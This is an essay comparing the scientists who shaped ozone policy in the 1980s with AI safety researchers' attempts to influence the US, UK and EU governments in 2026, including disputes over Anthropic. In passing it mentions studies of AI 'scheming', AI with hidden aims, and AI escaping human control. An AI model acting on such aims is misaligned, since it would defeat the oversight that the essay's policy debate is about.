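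AI companies have less control than this imaginary DuPont. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and some developers let people download their models and study them. But outsiders can see an unreleased model, its training and most of its logs only if the company lets them. The company's researchers can also retrain a faulty model or switch it off, whereas no chemist at DuPont could have done anything about chlorine already in the stratosphere. This strengthens the case for some good researchers staying at the companies. It also suggests that a government worried about capture would do better to secure outsiders' access to unreleased models and logs than to urge researchers to change employers.

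## Positions inside government

A government that gets access to unreleased models and logs still needs its own experts to interpret them. Experts can be involved in that work without having much power over it. A committee may only invite them to testify. A ministry may hire them and let them see drafts and attend meetings, but nobody has to act on their advice. They have far more influence if the post comes with a law that companies must obey, a budget that one minister can't easily cut, and regular contact with the people who negotiate with other countries. The ozone network had people in such posts, but very few AI safety researchers hold one.

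The UCLouvain chart, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, names 14 people, seven of whom worked for the US government or the UN Environment Programme. Besides those already mentioned, the seven include John Negroponte, Benedick's superior at the State Department; Richard Stolarski, a NASA physicist; and Peter Usher, a meteorologist at the UN programme. Part of Haas's argument is therefore circular, because if the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts as a member of the network, then the network had influence at the EPA by definition. A more useful question is what these people's posts allowed them to do.

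### The ozone duty in the Clean Air Act

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to say that the EPA administrator "shall propose regulations" to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer, if the effect could endanger public health or welfare. The regulations had to take feasibility and cost into account. The standard for acting was well short of proof, which mattered in a decade when estimates of ozone loss kept changing. Because Congress wrote "shall", citizens could sue an administrator who did nothing.

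The amendments also required the president to seek international agreements to protect the stratosphere, and specified which assistant secretary of state's bureau would handle the talks. Negroponte later held that post, with Benedick as a deputy. Congress had thus created a way for the science to reach the negotiators ten years before the Montreal Protocol.

The duty had little effect for several years. American agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but they did so under other laws. The EPA suggested wider limits in 1980 but didn't pursue them under Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first administrator. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for neglecting the 1977 provision. The settlement set a court-supervised deadline in 1987, later extended, for the EPA to decide whether to regulate. From then on, the agency's experts didn't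 have to persuade their superiors to take up the question, because the settlement required a decision.

### Watson and Benedick

Robert Watson, a British chemist, managed NASA's research programme on the upper atmosphere, so he could pay for research as well as comment on it. Congress had passed a law in 1975 instructing NASA to study the subject. Watson organised the international assessment of 1985, to which about 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed, and later chaired the Ozone Trends Panel. He also testified to Congress and explained the findings to the negotiators.

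He worked closely with scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which the chart leaves out. Susan Solomon of NOAA led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to investigate the ozone hole, and a larger expedition established the cause a year later. Daniel Albritton, who directed a NOAA laboratory, advised the American delegation.

An obvious weakness of this arrangement was that a small group of officials paid for much of the research, organised the panels that judged it and then told diplomats what it meant. A hostile critic could have called the process closed to outsiders. The best defence was that scientists from many countries wrote the assessments, NASA and its partners published them in full, and British scientists had found the ozone hole without NASA's help.

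Richard Benedick was a career diplomat with a doctorate in business administration who had served in Asia and Europe and run the State Department's population policy. He depended on scientists like Watson to tell him which claims would hold up when challenged. He knew how to turn those claims into a text that other governments might sign, and how to get his own government to approve it.

In November 1986, after other agencies had cleared it, the State Department approved formal authority for the talks. The authorization called for a freeze on the main ozone-destroying chemicals, followed by a long-term reduction of up to 95 percent. Opponents in Washington then had to reopen a decision the government had already made. American embassies presented the US case abroad. During the talks, Mostafa Tolba of the UN Environment Programme convened informal meetings with the heads of the main delegations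 to work on the text.

### The fight inside the Reagan administration

Early in 1987 several officials did try to reopen it, including Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, William Graham, the president's science adviser, and staff at the budget office. They complained that the State Department and the EPA had committed the country to drastic cuts without a proper review by senior officials. The dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, where the critics pressed for weaker or later controls.

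At the end of May, newspapers reported that Hodel favoured "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sun lotion, instead of a treaty. Hodel said he only wanted the president to see all the options. Critics replied that these measures would not protect crops and fish. In June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution supporting a strong treaty, and later that month Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA.

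The critics did influence the treaty talks. In Montreal the American delegation argued that the agreement should take effect only once countries responsible for 90 percent of consumption had joined, and settled for two thirds. Benedick, who defeated the critics, also wrote the best-known history of the negotiations, so most readers know their case through his account. Reagan's reasons for supporting the treaty are uncertain. He had had skin cancers removed, which may have influenced him, though nobody has shown that it did.

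Hodel far outranked Benedick, so seniority can't explain the result. Benedick's side held a position that was already official, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, defended it. The president's economic advisers had calculated that the benefits of controls would far exceed the costs. The court deadline also helped, because if the treaty had failed, the EPA might have had to regulate anyway, and American companies would have faced limits that their foreign competitors escaped. The senators who voted could also read the evidence for themselves.

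### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that specialises in measurement. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the institute had $10 million, around a dozen staff and, like its British and Japanese counterparts, no regulatory powers.

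Companies let the institute test their models voluntarily, and a company that withdrew would break no law. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Though the institute is small, its agreements cover most of the leading American developers.

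In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a shift of emphasis away from safety. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch (*Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, Open Magazine, 2026).

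NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. Staff are to lead unclassified evaluations of AI systems' abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control. The wording might still allow work on it, since an AI agent that hacks another company is a demonstrable risk, but a cautious director could easily leave it out.

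Under its mandate, the centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In 1977, by contrast, Congress told the State Department to seek common rules with other countries. An American AI expert at the centre who came to believe that the world needed a treaty would be under instructions to do almost the opposite of seeking one.

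### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House removed Burns four days into the job. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration, after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. A Commerce Department spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" of the replacement, Chris Fall. The department did not say publicly that Burns's former employer was the reason for the removal, but most outside observers assumed it was.

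Fall left in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Stanciuc describes Fall's departure as a resignation. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, first called it a resignation too in a letter to the commerce secretary, but a page later he wrote that public reports indicated the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. The evidence of an ouster is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

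Losing a director would matter less if the centre's experts still reached the people who decide, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that they did not. The centre employs some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the administration imposed export controls that took the model offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet the decision came out of a contest between people the president listened to. Politico listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none worked at CAISI.

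Hodel and Benedick also competed for a president's approval in 1987, but an expert agency was one of the contestants then. In 2026 others fought over the decision, and the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on it.

### The Associated Press report and what came after it

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved part of this work elsewhere. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models, and the director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing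 Unit at the Worst Possible Time* presents this as part of a White House struggle over who tests models and how much the public sees.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how well a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and the NSA has more experience with such material than a standards agency does. Budd, a Republican, accepted this but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers and companies learn from its findings.

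The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had recently asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The news agency cited two anonymous former officials and added that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

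The ozone experts won in 1987 partly because their case reached the president, which gives the hopeful view some support. But Thomas went to the cabinet committee as head of the EPA, which had a legal duty and a published risk assessment. If the White House had overruled the agency, the public would have known what advice had been rejected. With an informal reporting line, officials can tell the centre to drop a finding, or staff can drop it themselves because they guess it would be unwelcome, and nobody outside will know it existed.

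The centre has continued to publish some work. In July it released a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The centre's website also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out a week after the reported instruction to stop. In October the centre joined the NSA and others in issuing guidance on preparing for AI incidents, according to NSA (2026). On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it.

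So the centre can still publish advice on methods and criticise Chinese models, although Khanna complains that it no longer reports on their propaganda and censorship. The gap is in what it says about American models, the ones its own government could most easily regulate. The public also knows little about how the government tests those models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

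A bill in Congress would write the centre into law, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and it lapses if it fails to do so before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

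Even if the bill passes, it will do less than the 1977 provision did. It would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but according to Transformer it would mostly let the centre continue its current work. The ozone provision required an agency to act once it could reasonably anticipate harm, and let citizens sue if it didn't. Acting on dangerous models is not part of CAISSI's job, so nobody could sue it for finding one and doing nothing.

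### London and Brussels

The British institute began as a taskforce in April 2023 with about £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Like its American counterpart, it has no power to compel companies to do anything. Its advantages are money and connections. The Associated Press put the American centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer included a federal loan, which brought the American figure to $15 million, and put the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

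Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff and contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. Leung is probably the nearest counterpart to Watson in AI, because she is a senior figure in a body that produces evidence and has access to the head of government.

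Companies appear to take the British institute seriously. The documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American centre may have passed on its findings privately. The British findings still show that an institute without legal powers can be useful enough for companies to keep inviting it back.

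But only one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, is based in Britain, and an American company owns it. The US government's decisions matter more, as they did for ozone. Even if Leung fully convinced a prime minister, the prime minister couldn't stop a company from training a model in Texas.

The EU AI Office differs from both because it is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these powers. It also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a model they consider dangerous.

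| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to evaluate models on the EU market |
| Funding | $10 million to $15 million a year | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | €46.5 million to set it up |
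| Route to political leaders | Informal reporting to a White House office | An officer who also advises the prime minister | Part of the European Commission |

On paper, the AI Office comes closest to the EPA of 1987. The alert procedure is arguably better than anything the ozone scientists had, since they relied on an environmental group to take the government to court. But the office's powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe, while some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models under test. The commissioners are politicians and can choose how hard to press a foreign company. They will also meet resistance from Washington, where CAISSI's mandate includes opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

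AI safety expertise and legal power over AI are therefore in different places. Many of the experts work at the British institute, the EU has the law, and most of the companies are in the United States. For ozone in 1987, the United States had the experts, the legal power and the companies.

### The accusation of undue influence

Haas argued that taking over the channels through which governments make decisions helped the ozone experts succeed. Critics of AI safety groups describe much the same thing as an abuse. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports much AI safety work, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains and places the fellows. A few weeks earlier Politico's European edition had reported that people with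 links to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI catastrophe among the world's most serious problems, had gained influence over Rishi Sunak's government in London and its new taskforce.

The critics argued that politicians understood little about AI and relied heavily on whoever advised them. If one donor paid for many of those advisers, the donor's priorities would become the government's. The critics thought this drew attention towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. They also suspected that licensing rules for advanced AI would favour large companies, which can afford to comply. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, had been an early investor in Anthropic.

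Horizon replied that its funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work, and that the host offices choose and supervise the fellows. Defenders add that outside bodies have paid for experts in Congress for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973, and few people consider that program a conspiracy. Going without a fellow also doesn't make an office neutral, because it may rely more on lobbyists instead, and AI companies can afford to hire many.

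This answers part of the accusation. A donor who can't choose the fellows can still choose to fund fellowships on AI rather than, say, housing, and people already worried about AI are more likely to apply. That is enough to skew the advice a congressional office hears, even if nobody tells the fellows what to say. But the critics have not identified a law or regulation that would have turned out differently without the fellows, and several of the views they attribute to the fellows are also common among AI researchers with no connection to the programme.

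The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the charge, that a network controlled Washington's decisions on AI. Such a network would not have lost its preferred director in four days or let the White House silence the government's main testing body. A critic could answer that the influence was real in 2023 and that the administration was reacting against it. If so, the influence was fragile, since a link to Anthropic or to effective altruism, which had helped some people into government under one president, seems to have kept Burns out under the next.

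Watson could easily have been accused of the same thing. He funded ozone research, chaired panels that assessed it and briefed the negotiators, and he clearly thought the problem was serious. But NASA paid his salary under a programme that Congress had created, and a senator who distrusted him could ask another chemist to check the published data. AI advisers who depend on a private donor and on confidential tests cannot point to public funding or to data that outsiders can check.

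Disclosure helps a little, because readers who know about a connection can allow for it. In an article in favour of strengthening CAISI, Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The disclosure comes just after a lawyer interviewed for the article borrows an idea from one of that organisation's directors. But a member of Congress who hears the same idea from a fellow, a think tank and a journalist may not realise that the same donor supports all three, and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

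## Divisions within each group

By late November 2026, more than 1,000 people, including many AI safety researchers, had signed a statement condemning Anthropic, which the field had long counted as an ally. Officials could see that division was a problem in the field, while critics of AI safety groups fear that members agree too easily because they share a donor.

A network can be cohesive, in the sense of holding together behind a common position, and still argue constantly. What it argues about matters more than how bitterly:

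- Disputes over facts are about what is true, such as how fast a chemical reaction runs.
- Disputes over priorities are about which problem deserves attention first.
- Disputes over strategy are about what to ask governments or companies to do.
- Disputes over loyalty are about whom to trust and who may speak for the group.

A network of experts can survive disputes over facts because each side can say what evidence would change its mind, and the two sides can look for that evidence together. Scientists with rival theories of the ozone hole, for example, could all use the results of the same expedition. Disputes over priorities, such as whether a government should worry more about discrimination or extinction, can't be settled this way, so the two sides keep competing for the same money and the same minister's time. Disputes over strategy do more damage to the network because officials hear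 experts ask for incompatible things. Disputes over loyalty make all the others worse, because researchers who suspect one another's motives judge a finding by who produced it.

### Quarrels among the ozone scientists

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* notes that Rowland and Molina's warning got little publicity until September 1974, when they presented it at the national conference of the American Chemical Society. They also called for an end to the release of CFCs. For years afterwards, Rowland testified to legislators and gave interviews.

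Many chemists disapproved of Rowland's public call for a ban. They thought researchers should publish their findings and leave the decision to others, especially when the theory was only months old and nobody had detected any loss of ozone. Their concern was reasonable, because a scientist who has publicly demanded a ban may find it harder to admit contrary evidence. Rowland replied by asking what use it was to develop a science that can make predictions if scientists then just wait for them to come true.

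After Sherwood Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, the head of a company that made valves for the cans complained about him to the chancellor of his university, and a trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that he might be working for the KGB. By most accounts, few chemistry departments invited him to lecture for about a decade. His career survived, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Crutzen. But he had a permanent post at a public university, so his critics could not get him sacked. A younger chemist without that security, seeing how he was treated, might sensibly have kept quiet.

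Scientists also competed for credit. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, then at the University of Michigan, had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone before they knew that CFCs were carrying it into the stratosphere. A Harvard group that included McElroy was studying the same chemistry. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese researcher, reported unusually low ozone over Antarctica at a conference in Greece, months before Farman's paper appeared, but hardly anyone noticed. The Nobel Prize went only to Rowland, Molina and Crutzen. These rivalries did little harm to the scientists' case, because a government has more reason to believe a conclusion that competing groups both reach.

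The disagreement between American and British advisers was more serious. James Lovelock, the British chemist whose equipment had detected CFCs in the air, complained that Rowland acted like a missionary and asked for some British caution. Official advisers in London were similarly cautious. They had the same data as the Americans but wanted stronger proof of harm before recommending controls, whereas American agencies were more willing to act on a model's forecast.

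According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the committee that settled the European Community's position worked by consensus, so Britain, as a member, could block it and make other European governments wait. The gap between the British and American advisers narrowed mainly because the evidence improved. Britain's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group published reports in 1987 and 1988, and by the second, its members and the Americans described the atmosphere in much the same way.

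### What kept the ozone network usable

Almost everyone in the network wanted governments to limit CFCs, though some members would have settled for a freeze and others wanted a ban. A minister who chose a compromise between the two would still have cut CFCs. Nobody in the network thought the way to protect the ozone layer was to make CFCs more carefully than competitors did.

It also helped that different people did the campaigning and the assessing. Rowland could demand a ban while Watson organised panels that set out what would happen at various levels of emissions. Officials who found Rowland too zealous could rely on the panels, which included rival researchers. The separation was never complete, since McElroy was a leading researcher who also told the Senate in 1987 what policy he wanted. But by then a government could check his account against several others.

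The ozone scientists directed most of their real hostility at outsiders. In a footnote to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas reports great tension between their network and its opponents, and quotes a scientist at a non-governmental organisation who called those opponents "Martians". A common opponent can hold a group together. AI safety researchers increasingly direct that sort of language at one another.

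### A close-knit field

The divisions among AI safety researchers are surprising, because the best-known study of the field's culture found it close-knit. Ahmed and co-authors examined how the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) had merged into a single epistemic community.

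In their account, each activity supports the others. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. In 2022 the community received a large amount of money from the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange went bankrupt within the year and the fund dissolved, but the community continued.

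The study is qualitative, so it can show how beliefs spread but not how many people hold them. It also draws on forums where like-minded people gather, so it was likely to find shared beliefs. Still, it helps explain the later split, in which many members now argue about whether the imagined student, in taking that job, was helping to solve the problem or cause it.

Transformer makes the related criticism that the field is insular. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends, former colleagues or partners at the organisations they are supposed to scrutinise. Many publish on forums and preprint servers rather than in journals. Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, and one reason they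 gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

Insularity can distort research. A group of scientists quoted by Transformer compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with ape-language research fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. Without dismissing the risk, the scientists argued that people who already expect AI to go rogue need stricter methods to avoid seeing what they expect. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) "misguided", and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

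The researchers say peer review is too slow for their field. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. This is a good reason to publish before review, but not to skip outside review altogether.

Members of a close-knit field can share funders, forums and friends but still split into factions that want opposite things from governments. Their closeness may make the quarrels worse, because a disagreement about strategy is then also a disagreement with a former colleague, and few respected outsiders can judge it.

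### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The oldest division is over which harms deserve attention. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are among the best-known critics of the focus on catastrophe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that talk of a hypothetical future distracted from the harm companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power in a few hands.

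People on the other side, such as Hendrycks and Bengio, don't deny these harms, but they argue that a society can correct an unfair hiring algorithm after it does damage and cannot recover from extinction. Two months after the call for a pause, Hendrycks's organisation published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Hinton, Bengio and the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Many critics were suspicious of the company heads' support, because warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful.

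This dispute is partly about facts, since many of the critics doubt that catastrophe is likely, and partly about priorities. Yet the two camps can often support the same law. A requirement to let outsiders inspect a model would help both people looking for racial bias and people looking for hidden aims, though the two groups would compete over what the inspectors check first.

### Halting development and building it carefully

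In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatures soon after the call's release. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed supporters including Prince Harry, three members of the European Parliament, about half a dozen former members of Congress, and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

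Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds the opposing view. He argues that if a company shows it can build advanced AI responsibly and still succeed, its rivals will have to raise their standards, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, he said this works far better when the company is at the frontier. By his reasoning, Anthropic has to keep building the most capable models it can.

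Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Anthropic's leaders in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), which he posted as So8res. He noted that the heads of AI companies admit to a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely. Soares was not sure whether that excuse could ever be good enough, but he was sure that anyone who relies on it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He thought Anthropic's leaders had not done so.

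Amodei and Soares could agree completely about how careful Anthropic is and still disagree about whether it should exist, because they would also have to settle how much it speeds up the race to build superintelligence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But suppose that by joining it also speeds up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety, so that both risks rise by half, to 30 and 15 percent. The overall risk is then 22.5 percent, higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

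AI safety researchers probably also disagree about how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company looks very good if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problem is well beyond them. No experiment so far can show which is true.

One position between racing and stopping is to slow AI development down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, and Amodei also signed. The Center for AI Safety, which would soon lead the campaign against Anthropic, wanted to slow down too. Its *AISN #78* argued that making computer systems secure enough to contain AI will probably take years, while AI's abilities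 are advancing much faster.

### Binding law and company commitments

Hardly anyone in the field publicly says that companies should regulate themselves indefinitely. The dispute is over how strict the law should be, who should write it, and what companies should promise in the meantime. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Amodei as differing from the rest of the industry in wanting mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release.

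In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices and that would have overridden a good deal of state AI law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put proposals Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language because policymakers had asked to see it. He said it left out some things the company would like to become law. Ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could go into a bill.

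Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because circulating a bill shows Congress what its backers would accept, and the company seemed ready to accept terms he could not support. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

Calvin also criticised Anthropic for revising its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. His argument makes sense for a company that fears its rivals would carry on without it. It also supports the critics' case for legislation, because a company can revise its own promises when they become expensive to keep, which is when they matter most.

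### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

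The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes joining a "rare coalition", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) state in *AISN #86* that the centre led the effort. They counted more than 1,000 signatories to the statement by 24 November. The statement was timed to coincide with the largest share sale in history, which raised more than $81 billion.

The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the AI safety researchers Soares, Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Stephen Casper, who co-led the research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who campaigns for a halt, also signed, as did the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury and the philosopher Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the ideas that brought many of the safety researchers into the field. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker,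 three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Max Tegmark, whose institute wants to prohibit superintelligence.

These people had different reasons, and the wording let them all sign. Those who fear loss of control can sign because of the phrase about escaping human control, and those who fear monopoly because of the phrase about power. The charge about lobbying is worded especially broadly. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI safety bills, but the statement mentions only "self-serving regulation". A supporter of strict laws can read this as a complaint that Anthropic's proposals are too weak, while an accelerationist can read it as a complaint that Anthropic wants rules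 that would crush smaller competitors. Hendrycks acknowledged that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

The list is weaker evidence about Anthropic than it looks. A Fields Medal does not qualify anyone to judge a company's safety practices, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a rival, xAI. The statement also concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles Anthropic out for how it presents itself. Neither Hinton nor Bengio is among the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website. But Anthropic does not deny the main facts, which are that it dropped the unilateral commitments and is trying to build more capable systems while warning about them.

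A company spokesperson, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, answered that Anthropic still aims for a race to the top, in which care and profit go together and rivals try to outdo one another on safety. In October, before the statement existed, Amodei had given a fuller defence in his reply to Calvin. He listed measures that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to the Mythos model, the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and the clash with the Pentagon. He granted that some of the decisions Calvin criticised were mistakes, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were real but suspected that other considerations had forced several of them.

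Both lists can be accurate, because they concern different questions. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic gives up some profit for safety, perhaps more than its rivals do. His critics question whether any company should be doing this work under present conditions, and more examples of lost profit would not settle that.

By then the quarrel was largely about loyalty. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters for a ban on AI that builds better AI. Some of the best evidence about AI risk comes from Anthropic's researchers. If their peers stop trusting them, governments will find that evidence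 harder to use, even when it is accurate.

### The argument from division

It is tempting to conclude that a field in this state cannot influence anyone. The argument goes like this:

1. Governments need a common position from experts before they will act on expert advice.
2. AI safety researchers lack a common position.
3. Opponents of regulation can quote one faction against another.
4. So AI safety researchers will fail to influence governments.

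The third premise is true. A senator who opposes Amodei's proposal for mandatory vetting can now cite more than 1,000 people, including AI safety researchers, who say Amodei's company lobbies in its own interest. The senator can do this without mentioning that many of them want stricter rules than Amodei does.

The other two premises are too broad. Governments need experts to agree about a particular measure, which is much less than agreeing about the whole subject. In 1987 scientists still disputed what had caused the ozone hole, but those in the network agreed that less CFC would be better. So the test for AI is whether people who quarrel about Anthropic, or about halting development, can nevertheless support the same request. Their open letters since 2023 give a mixed answer:

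| Letter | Who signed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Company heads and leading academics | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction, with no specific measure |
| October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, celebrities and two company employees | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 company employees | US government support for tools to pace development |
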